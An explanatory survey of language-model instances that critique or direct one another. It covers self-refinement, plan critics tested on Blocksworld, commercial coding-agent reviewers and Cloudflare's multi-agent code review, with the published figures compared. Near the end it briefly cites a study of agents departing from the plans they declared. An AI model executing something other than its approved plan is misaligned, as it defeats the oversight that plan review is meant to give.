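# Language model instances that critique or direct one another: documented uses and what they achieve

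## What it means for one model instance to critique or direct another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, and many copies of the same model can run at once. Since about 2023, developers have used several copies together on one job. In one arrangement, one copy writes a plan, a computer program or a mathematical proof, and another looks for faults in it. In another, one copy splits a large job into pieces, gives them to other copies and assembles their results. Commercial coding tools now include this second arrangement.

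It is harder to establish whether the extra copies are worth running, and the evidence varies in quality. Much of it comes from developers describing their own systems. Some comes from single demonstrations, which show that an arrangement can produce a good result at least once. Only controlled experiments, in which researchers run the same tasks with and without the second copy, can measure how much that copy contributed.

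### Instances, contexts and harnesses

An instance is one running copy of a language model with its own context, which is all the text it works from: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results that tools have returned. Two instances may share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. They are then the same model and differ only in their context. A model on its own keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, so a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because a program feeds the earlier text back in each time.

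That surrounding program is the harness. It passes messages, runs tools and determines when to stop. An agent is an instance that acts in steps inside a harness, using tools and reading their results before taking the next step. Usage varies. Hugging Face distinguishes the harness from the "scaffold" of instructions and tool descriptions, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms.

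The remaining terms name roles. The generator produces the plan, code or proof. The critic, also called an evaluator, reviewer or verifier, judges that work and identifies its faults. The director, also called an orchestrator, planner, lead agent or manager, sets goals or hands out tasks. Any capable model can fill any of these roles, since a harness assigns a role mostly by putting different instructions at the top of an instance's context.

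### The two loops

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the critique loop that needs one model and three prompts.

1. The harness gives the model the task and keeps the draft that comes back.
2. The harness gives the model the task and the draft, and asks for feedback that points to particular passages and proposes a concrete change.
3. The harness gives the model the task again, with every draft and every piece of feedback so far, and asks for a new draft.
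4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed (four at most in these experiments).

In one of the paper's examples, the draft is a short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model giving feedback says this is slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next draft uses.

In step 2 the model sees only the task and the latest draft. The call that writes the feedback is therefore a separate instance by the definition above, although Madaan and colleagues call this self-feedback. Whether a model is checking its own work or another instance's depends on which text the harness carries over from one call to the next, so research on "self-correction" is directly relevant to pairs of instances.

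Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), a guide based on the company's work with developers, warns that without a limit, the evaluator can keep finding minor faults and the generator can keep adjusting well after quality has levelled off. It also tells developers to try the task with a single agent first and keep that result as a baseline.

In the directing loop, the director writes a task, and the harness starts a new instance with that text as its instructions. The new instance reads files, searches or runs code until it has something to report. The director reads the report and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes such a worker as an isolated Claude instance that returns only its result, so the dozens of files it may have read stay out of the director's context. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in much the same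 way. It starts the workers, forwards follow-up instructions, waits for results and closes the workers down. OpenAI's *Subagents* adds that this uses more tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) than a comparable run with one agent. A director that sees only the final report also can't tell whether a job reported as finished really is finished, unless it has the work checked.

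A system can combine the two loops freely, and a diagram of which instance sends messages to which does not show the system's purpose. Huang and Zhou (2026) observe in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that one central instance with several workers may be carrying out a plan, consulting specialists or monitoring the others. They also distinguish critics by where the feedback comes from: the same model under a different prompt, a different model, or a tool such as a test suite, whose verdict does not depend on a language model's judgement.

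### Four things change at once

A developer who adds a second instance always changes the amount of computation, usually changes the context and instructions, and sometimes changes the model. Any of these changes could explain an improvement in the results.

Presenting an error as someone else's can make a model much more likely to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors in answers and showed each model the identical text, either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the correction rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. The effect was smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When these were presented as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them.

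In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested the practical remedy of opening a new session and showing the reviewer only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are correct. Fresh-session review scored 28.6%, better than the 21.7% for a second review in the old session. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh-session score to show which is better. The paper's first version claimed an advantage over the single review as well, but Song withdrew that claim in the second version after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

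Instructions added by a critique prompt are easier to overlook. In one Self-Refine task, they accounted for the whole apparent gain from critique. The task was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, and critique raised the share of words covered from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt never clearly told the model to use every word, whereas the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. When they added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to use every word, the first draft covered 81.8%, and a round of critique lowered that to 75.1%.

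Cross-model review can help because a model with different training may have different blind spots. The reviewer may also be a better model overall, in which case the fair comparison is with having that model do the task itself.

Critique also uses more computation. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a round of critique took three calls to the model, while a plain answer took one. Extra calls are useful even without critique, because a developer can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate in which three instances read and criticised one another's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single answer from one instance was right 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which produced nine responses, reached 83.0%, but a vote over nine independent responses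 reached 88.2%.

In the Self-Refine experiments, part of the gain also came without critique. On a task of inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with a single draft, 48.0 when it rewrote its draft without feedback, and 56.4 with the full loop, so more than two fifths of the gain needed no critic. On another task, rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, the loop failed completely without feedback. The share of the gain due to critique therefore differs from task to task, and measuring it requires a comparison at matched compute, in which the single instance may use as many calls or tokens as the pair. Several works have since made such comparisons. One of them, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), found no method significantly better than repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens.

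### A model of one round

Simple arithmetic shows when critique can be expected to help. Suppose the generator is right with probability p. The critic flags wrong work at rate d (detection) and correct work at rate f (false alarms). Revision fixes flagged wrong work at rate r and makes flagged correct work wrong at rate b. Work that the critic does not flag stays unchanged.

Correct work survives unless the critic flags it and the revision spoils it, which happens at rate fb. Wrong work becomes correct if the critic flags it and the revision repairs it, at rate dr. Accuracy after the round is therefore

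p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr

and this is higher than p only when p is below dr/(dr + fb).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a critic flags half of wrong answers (d = 0.5) and a fifth of right ones (f = 0.2), and that revision repairs 40% of the flagged wrong answers (r = 0.4) and spoils 30% of the flagged right ones (b = 0.3). Out of 1,000 tasks, a generator with p = 0.60 gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The critic flags 120 of the right answers, of which revision spoils 36, and 200 of the wrong ones, of which revision repairs 80. Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.644. With the same critic and a generator with p = 0.90, revision spoils 54 of the 900 right answers and repairs 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.866. The break-even point is p ≈ 0.77.

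The same critic can thus help a weak generator and harm a strong one. The false-alarm rate, f, matters most for a strong generator. Cutting f from 0.2 to 0.05 in the example raises the break-even point to 0.93. If f is zero, as with a test that never fails correct work, the loop cannot lower accuracy. Researchers can measure d and f directly for plan critics, because a program can determine whether a plan works.

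*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) split accuracy into the same two parts, keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used the split to measure 29 open models that revised their own answers with no outside help. These runs had no separate critic, so only the products fb and dr are observable. The table gives four cases from GSM8K and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions). The accuracies and break-even points follow from Zhang's counts.

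| Model and test | Right before | Correct answers spoiled (fb) | Wrong answers repaired (dr) | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 88.2% |

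The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it started with so few correct answers. The larger one started just above the accuracy at which its corrections and new errors would cancel out, and it lost a point.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy converges to a fixed value. In the notation used here, that value is dr/(dr + fb), the break-even point. With the invented numbers, accuracy rises towards 0.77 if the generator starts at 0.60 and falls towards 0.77 if it starts at 0.90.

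The model also allows a comparison between critique and voting at similar computation. On a question with two possible answers, a majority vote over three independent attempts raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.648 and from 0.90 to 0.972. One round of critique, which takes about as many calls, gave 0.644 and 0.866. Real votes gain less because a language model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. The mathematical model is also crude in counting work as simply right or wrong and in treating d as fixed, since the mistakes that a strong generator still makes are probably the hardest to spot.

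### How the findings have shifted since 2023

Madaan and colleagues reported that their loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The gains were largest where people or GPT-4 judged the quality of the text, as with dialogue replies. On mathematics the gains were between 0 and 0.2 points, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's comment on its own solution amounted to "everything looks good". About a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so even if every objection had been to a wrong one, d, the share of wrong solutions that drew an objection, could not have been much above 0.24.

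Huang and colleagues then tested reasoning tasks more widely and found that the models of that time did not reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the harness stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, but slipped to 74.7% when the model had to decide whether to change its answer. GPT-3.5 could therefore correct a fair share of its mistakes when they were identified for it, but could not reliably identify them itself.

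Tools can supply some of that judgement. In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues had the model check its draft with a search engine or by running code, then revise the draft using the results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ChatGPT scored 42.8 (again F1) with step-by-step reasoning, 46.1 with critique but no search, and 52.9 with critique and search. Critique doesn't account for all of this gain, because a rival method that let the model search while answering scored 50.2 without a critic. On AmbigNQ, another question set, the rival method scored 64.8 and CRITIC scored 74.9, so checking afterwards did help there. The tool mattered less for arithmetic. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points on GSM8K with the tool and 4.5 without it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, concluded that correction worked with reliable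 external feedback or with large-scale training for the purpose, and that nobody had yet shown it working in general tasks through prompting alone.

Later results have changed this picture, mainly because training has changed. Tsui counted words that tend to mark a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in data used in later stages of training. The typical example had none in older collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some ability to recover from planted errors in every model it tested, including those their makers did not present as reasoning models. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after training in verification, and that the skill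 carries over to other models' solutions.

Revision without outside evidence lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test that Zhang surveyed. The losses were most common on BoolQ, where urging the model more strongly to switch answers did more harm than good. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that a second pass can also raise the score merely by putting an answer into a form that the scoring program can read. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the 25 points that Llama-3.1-8B gained from its very low starting score may come from repaired formatting.

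## Critiquing a plan before it is carried out

Jules is Google's coding agent. A user gives it a task in a software project, and it writes a plan, changes the code and runs the tests. Since January 2026 a second agent, the Planning Critic, has reviewed every plan that goes ahead without a human's approval, before Jules executes any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer task failures, with slightly more time spent on planning.

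A critic can check a plan in place of a user who doesn't read it. Google's *Changelog* (2025) records that in August 2025 Jules gained a mode in which it asks the user questions and works out the plan with them. A user can also let a plan go ahead unread. Jules already had a critic by then, but it examined the finished code, in a single pass, according to Google's *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*. The same post mentions a critic that acts before planning as a possible later version.

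The 9.5% figure comes from Google, which develops Jules. Google doesn't say how many tasks it counted, what it counted as a failure, or whether Jules worked with and without the critic over the same period. If Google compared one month with the next, the figure includes the effect of any other improvements to Jules in between. It is also unclear whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If 20 of every 100 tasks failed before, a relative reduction of 9.5% leaves about 18 failures, while a reduction of 9.5 percentage points leaves 10 or 11. Google's wording ("a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates") fits a relative reduction better. The critic also refines the plans it reviews, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt at planning. Google appears to have published no further figures.

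### A small plan and its critique

It is hard to know whether a plan for changing software will work until someone tries it. Researchers have therefore studied plan critics mainly on toy problems with fixed rules, especially Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand has four actions, each with preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the hand can perform the action.

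- Pick up a block from the table: the block is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty.
- Put a block down on the table: the hand is holding it.
- Stack a block on another: the hand is holding the first block, and nothing is on top of the other.
- Unstack a block from another: the block is on that other block, nothing is on top of it, and the hand is empty.

Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A generator proposes this plan:

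1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up B.
6. Stack B on C.

A useful critique would read: "Step 5 fails because the hand can pick up B only if nothing is on it, and step 4 put A on it. Build the tower from the bottom. After step 2, pick up B and stack it on C, then pick up A and stack it on B."

This critique identifies the action, the unmet condition and the repair. A simple program can find the first two by stepping through the plan and tracking where every block is. The repair is harder to find. The most obvious one, taking A off B again just before step 5, makes step 5 possible but undoes step 4, so the hand has to put A back at the end. The resulting plan works but takes ten steps, compared with six for the reordered plan.

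### GPT-4 as its own plan critic

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 as both generator and critic of plans for 100 random Blocksworld problems. The generator saw the rules, one solved example and the new problem. The critic saw the rules, the problem and the proposed plan, and could write its feedback in any form. The two alternated until the critic approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with VAL, a program that executes a plan against the formal rules and reports the first action that fails or the goals left unmet.

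GPT-4 alone solved 40 of the 100 problems. It solved 55 when it critiqued its own plans and 88 when it received feedback from VAL. Valmeekam and colleagues write that self-critique appears to diminish performance, but this is true only in comparison with VAL's feedback. They also note that the rise from 40 to 55 may have come from the extra attempts.

The critic failed to catch most of the invalid plans, approving 38 of the 45 among the final plans. It wrongly rejected only one of the 55 valid plans. (The paper calls the 38 wrong approvals "false positives" because it treats approval as the positive verdict.) In the accuracy formula from the previous section, d was 0.16 and f was 0.02.

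That value of d makes the critic look worse than it was, because the loop stops as soon as the critic approves, so all the final plans are ones it approved, apart from eight that ran out of rounds. In a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans. It approved 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). These counts imply that 82% of the verdicts were right, but the paper gives 72%, so the rates are only approximate. Even so, a critic that catches most faulty plans can let many through a loop, because each new round gives the generator another chance to produce a fault the critic misses.

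GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and developers have since replaced it with much stronger models, so these percentages are out of date. The design of the experiments is still useful because a program checks every plan, so the critic's own errors can be counted.

### The case for an external validator

Stechly and colleagues ran the same comparison on four tasks, with 100 problems each. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts. In graph colouring, GPT-4 has to colour a set of points so that no two linked points have the same colour, and in the Game of 24 it has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In the last two columns of the table, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question afresh until the checking program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

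| Task | Single answer | GPT-4's own critique | Program replies only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |

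Self-critique lowered the score on every task except Blocksworld, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop kept discarding good answers and ended on worse ones. An exact plan checker never rejects a valid plan, so adding one cannot lower the score.

Much of the validator's benefit came from picking out correct answers among repeated attempts. GPT-4 did better with 25 fresh attempts and no critique than with any kind of feedback on every task except Blocksworld. The fresh attempts also used shorter prompts, because they didn't include a growing history of failures. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters much less than earlier work had claimed, and that a language model is best used to generate ideas for a reliable checker to test.

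Their own Blocksworld results qualify this. Naming the failed action and its unmet condition raised the score from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for the same number of fresh attempts. Listing every error gave 83%, so naming the first was enough. The 2023 study had found a smaller difference, with 37 of 50 problems solved after a bare verdict and 43 after the first error was named. It interpreted this as a sign that detail hardly matters, but 50 problems are too few to show that.

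Voting did better than debate on the arithmetic problems in the previous section, but it barely helped with Blocksworld planning. Taking the most common of 15 plans scored 42%, against 40% for a single plan. Many different plans can solve the same problem, so correct plans don't all match the way correct answers to an arithmetic problem do. A planning system therefore needs a program or another instance to judge its plans.

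Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed a design on this basis in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), in which the model generates plans and external checkers determine which ones are correct. Stechly and colleagues expect practical systems to use several partial checkers, each covering the criteria it has access to, and to go ahead with a plan when all of them accept it.

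VAL requires someone to write a formal description of every action, its preconditions and its effects. No such description exists for a typical software project, where the closest thing to a validator is a test suite, which needs finished code. A reviewer that reads plans in ordinary language, such as the Planning Critic, is useful only if a model can do a reasonable part of VAL's checking on its own.

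### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, found that it can, on problems whose rules the critic can read. The team, at Google DeepMind, worked mostly with Gemini 1.5 Pro in a version from October 2024. Their critic receives the formal rules, the problem and the plan, and must do three things for each action in turn:

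1. Copy the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Check whether each one holds.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt tells the critic not to skip steps and to end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, is wrong, or does not reach the goal. In effect, the model imitates VAL in writing. If the critic rejects the plan, the harness adds the plan and the critique to the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds.

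The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and Mini-Grid problems involve a robot that needs keys to move between rooms. The standard test sets had 600 to 1,000 problems. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of the validator's gain that the model achieved by itself.

| Test | No critique | Self-critique | Validator's feedback | Share of the validator's gain |
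|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In 2023, GPT-4's own critique achieved 31% of the validator's gain. Here, the share is as low only on the hard Mini-Grid problems, where the gain from critique is within the margin of error.

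Bohnet and colleagues have good evidence that much of this improvement came from the method rather than from newer models. They removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another and tested the same model on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, where it solved about 56% at the first attempt. The full prompt, without worked examples of critiques, raised this to 79.5%. Removing the rules of Blocksworld lowered the figure to 74.4%, and removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. With only an instruction to evaluate carefully step by step, and none to verify each action, the loop reached 57.5%, hardly better than no critique. This version also used 3,400 calls to the model, compared with 6,100 for the full prompt, because the critic approved plans sooner.

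Tests with the older prompts support the same conclusion. On problems in ordinary English, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 18.5% to 19.2% with a critique template from Stechly and colleagues, and from 20.3% to 29.7% with a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On problems in formal notation, its score rose from 39.2% to 65.0% with the same kind of step-by-step template.

The model matters too. The new prompt raised GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on Logistics. A critic must be able to follow the procedure without losing track of the blocks. Testing the prompt on the original GPT-4 would have separated the two explanations more cleanly, but Bohnet and colleagues did not do this.

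Part of the gain may come simply from letting the model reason in writing. The planning prompt told it to output only the plan, so the critique was its first chance to reason this way. Bohnet and colleagues list their results on nine small test sets of 21 problems each beside earlier results for step-by-step reasoning without a critic. On Movie, critique raised accuracy from 3.8% to 100%, but step-by-step reasoning had already reached 100%. On Ferry, step-by-step reasoning had reached 95%, while critique reached 61.9%. Critique did better on six of the nine sets, sometimes by a wide margin (91.4% against 50% on Satellite), though the results being compared come from different experiments. A fairer baseline would be a planner that reasons before it answers, as most current models do. The gain from critique would probably be smaller against that baseline.

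The critic's remaining mistakes were mostly missed errors, as in 2023, and false alarms were very rare, so a stricter critic should help. Requiring two critiques to agree before a plan could pass raised accuracy on the validation problems from 79.7% to 84.5%. A majority vote among five critiques gave 84.6%. Both methods roughly doubled the number of calls.

In one trace from the paper, the critic correctly rejects a plan but gets a fact wrong. The plan's ninth action was to pick up block b2 while b3 sat on top of it. The critic correctly said that b2 was not clear, but wrongly added that b2 was not on the table, where the plan had put it five steps earlier. The generator's next plan removed b3 first, but b5 was by then on top of b3, so that plan failed too. The plan after that reached the goal in six actions but failed because of an unnecessary seventh, which was to pick up b1 from the table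 when b1 was not on it. The critic reported this error but did not notice that the plan could have ended after the sixth action. The trace ends with the critic, whose instructions cover only whether a plan works, approving a plan that needlessly lifts b1 off another block and puts it straight back.

### A less favourable result from 2026

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act as they go. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, and a program checked every action against a formal model of the task that the agent could not see. Four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, ran 1,800 episodes in total. In the acting part of the experiment, the agent could either look at the current state or change it, and a single action with an unmet precondition ended the episode.

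Adding a critic did not improve on a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Agents completed at most 40% of the solvable tasks in this setting, although the best configuration solved 78% when it only had to write a complete plan. Unmet preconditions ended most of the failed episodes. The agents changed the state far more often than they looked at it, which probably explains why the critic helped so little. A critic in this setting has only the facts the agent has looked up, whereas Bohnet's critic works from a complete list of the facts at the start.

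The agents also recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of cases. None of the experiments described so far has the critic judge whether a task is possible. Bohnet and colleagues allow their loop to end in three ways, none of which is a finding that no plan can reach the goal. On an impossible task, the loop would keep generating new plans until the rounds ran out or the critic approved a bad one.

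### A critic that chooses the next step

A critic can also intervene while the plan is being made. *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes CR-Planner, in which small trained critics guide GPT-4o through a hard problem.

1. A critic scores three possible sub-goals: reason further, write a search query, or retrieve a document. The harness takes the one with the highest score.
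2. GPT-4o writes three candidate pieces of reasoning or three queries. If the sub-goal is to retrieve a document, a search program supplies the candidates.
3. Another critic, with training for that kind of sub-goal, scores the candidates, and the harness keeps the best.
4. The process repeats until the text contains a complete answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

To train the critics, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same partial solution many times and compared the final answers with the known ones. They gave more credit to steps that tended to lead to right answers, and the critics learned to rank those steps above the alternatives.

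On 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest, GPT-4o alone solved 10.1% and CR-Planner solved 17.6%. On 206 mathematics questions that require theorems, CR-Planner raised accuracy from 39.8% to 53.4%. Fixed retrieval without critics lowered the contest score to 8.5%, because irrelevant documents misled the model. Much of the critics' contribution therefore seems to come from deciding when to search and which document to keep, although Li and colleagues found that CR-Planner still solved 14.3% of the contest problems with retrieval switched off. Using GPT-4o as the critic also beat the baseline, but by less than using the trained critics.

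The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, since CR-Planner samples several candidates at each step and a plain answer samples one. A simpler method from earlier research also did as well on the contest problems. It combined retrieval with Reflexion, which runs the generated code on a few test cases and feeds the results back, and it reached 18.1%. CR-Planner with Reflexion reached 22.8%, so the critics and the test runs seem to catch different mistakes.

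These critics output only a score. They never state that a step is wrong or explain how to repair it, so CR-Planner is evidence about choosing between possible next steps and has little to do with the kind of critique in the Blocksworld example.

### Plans for real software

Evidence from software projects is weaker because there is no validator to count the critic's errors. A practitioner's account by Tech Trenches gives a good idea of what a plan review finds. The author uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and has two subagents review each plan before any code is written, one for architecture and security and the other for coding patterns and conventions. They found eight faults in a plan to redesign a chat page, including a change to the content width that would have affected every user of the site, a sidebar in the wrong layer of the program, and a duplicate of a confirmation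 dialog that could have been reused. A second review, with no memory of the first, found four more.

This is an anecdote, with no comparable project that skipped the plan review, and the author doesn't report how many of the reviewers' objections were false alarms. Finding twelve faults also doesn't show that the plan was then sound. The author writes that something is usually still missing after the subagents approve a plan, and code review of the same redesign later found another twelve problems. The second pass found four faults, so the first was not exhaustive, unless those faults came from the changes made after it.

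In April 2026 GitHub introduced a similar arrangement in its coding agent, Copilot CLI. The critic, called Rubber Duck, is a model from a different developer than the model doing the work. GitHub reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of difficult tasks from real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On tasks that involve three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing in May, with a Claude critic for sessions that run on a GPT model.

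GitHub expects the largest gains from reviews of plans, because a bad early decision affects everything that follows. Its figures can't confirm this, because Rubber Duck also reviews finished code and tests, and GitHub reports the results for all three together. GitHub also doesn't report how GPT-5.4, the critic, scores when working alone, so the pair may be no better than the critic by itself.

Some workflows require approval of the plan before work continues. The instructions in *Adversarial Review* (2026) forbid the main agent to write code until it, a reviewer and a critic all agree on the plan, and they require a separate review of the code afterwards. But a plan critic cannot prevent the agent from failing to follow an approved plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes agents that depart from their own plans during the work. The largest gains in that study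 came from changing how the agent executed its plan. With a program suited to each type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a set of real software repairs.

### Does critique make plans more concrete?

In the experiments, critique made Blocksworld plans correct more often. Developers often describe plan critique as a way of making plans more concrete, and GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, for example, promises "concrete, actionable feedback". The experiments do not test this claim, because every step of a Blocksworld plan already names an action and the blocks it applies to, which makes the plan completely concrete before any critique.

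Bohnet and colleagues obtained nearly all of their gain by telling the critic exactly what to check and in what order. Stechly and colleagues found that feedback naming the failed action helped greatly in Blocksworld but not in Mystery Blocksworld or graph colouring, so such detail helps only where the generator can use it.

The practitioner's account comes closest to the original claim. Several of the faults in the chat redesign were missing details, such as how to define icons that work with the project's interface library, and adding such details makes a plan more concrete. But some details are hard to settle before any code exists. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) starts from this problem: general advice on how to solve a task can mislead the model that writes the code. In its design, that model therefore writes a solution first, and a reviewer then points to particular lines.

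The concreteness of a plan is measurable, at least for code. In *Harness Handbook* (2026), a language model compares each plan with an answer key and scores it from 0 to 5 on each of three points: whether it names every place in the code that has to change, avoids unrelated files, and bases its reasoning on the actual code. Scoring the same plans before and after critique would test whether critique makes them more concrete. A critic that only made plans longer would gain little, since each irrelevant file it added would lower the second score.

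## Reviewing finished code with a second instance

Finished code is easier to check than a plan, because a developer can run it. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and some serious faults, such as a password left in a file, don't cause any test to fail. Many software teams therefore have a second person read each change before it is merged into the main code. One or more model instances can now do this review.

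### One merge request at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the company, which runs internet infrastructure, reviews changes to its own software. An engineer submits a change as a merge request, which needs approval before it becomes part of the main code. Engineers often waited hours for a first review from a colleague. Now a group of instances reads the change first.

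1. A program removes files that are not worth reading, such as compressed code and lists of dependency versions. It also removes most generated files, but keeps database migrations, which change how data is stored.
2. The program sorts the change by size and risk. Up to 10 changed lines get one general reviewer, up to 100 get a few reviewers, and anything larger gets all the specialists. A change to files concerned with logins or encryption gets the full set whatever its size.
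3. The harness starts a coordinator, normally Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, and gives it the engineer's description, earlier comments and the location of the changed files.
4. The coordinator starts up to seven reviewers at once, each in its own session. Their subjects are code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents. Cheaper models do this work, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.5.
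5. Each reviewer reads the parts of the change that concern it, searches the rest of the project if necessary, and grades its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. A critical finding is one that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit.
6. The coordinator merges duplicates, judges how severe each problem really is, and drops speculation, trivial complaints and false alarms. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code to check.
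7. The coordinator posts one comment with a verdict. A critical finding blocks the merge, while a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not.

When the engineer submits a correction, the review runs again, and the coordinator receives its earlier findings and any replies. It drops findings the engineer has fixed and repeats the others. A reply of "won't fix" closes a finding. If the engineer writes "I disagree" and gives reasons, the coordinator either closes the finding or defends it. In an emergency, an engineer can force approval by writing "break glass".

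The system uses both loops from the first section: the coordinator directs the reviewers and then critiques their findings. The critique should lower the false-alarm rate, f, but it also lowers the detection rate, d, whenever the coordinator drops a correct finding. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator drops or how many of those were correct.

Cloudflare's earlier attempt used a single broad prompt that gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. The specialists now have narrow instructions that include a list of things to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must not report risks that depend on unlikely conditions or problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these prohibitions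 the most valuable part of the prompts.

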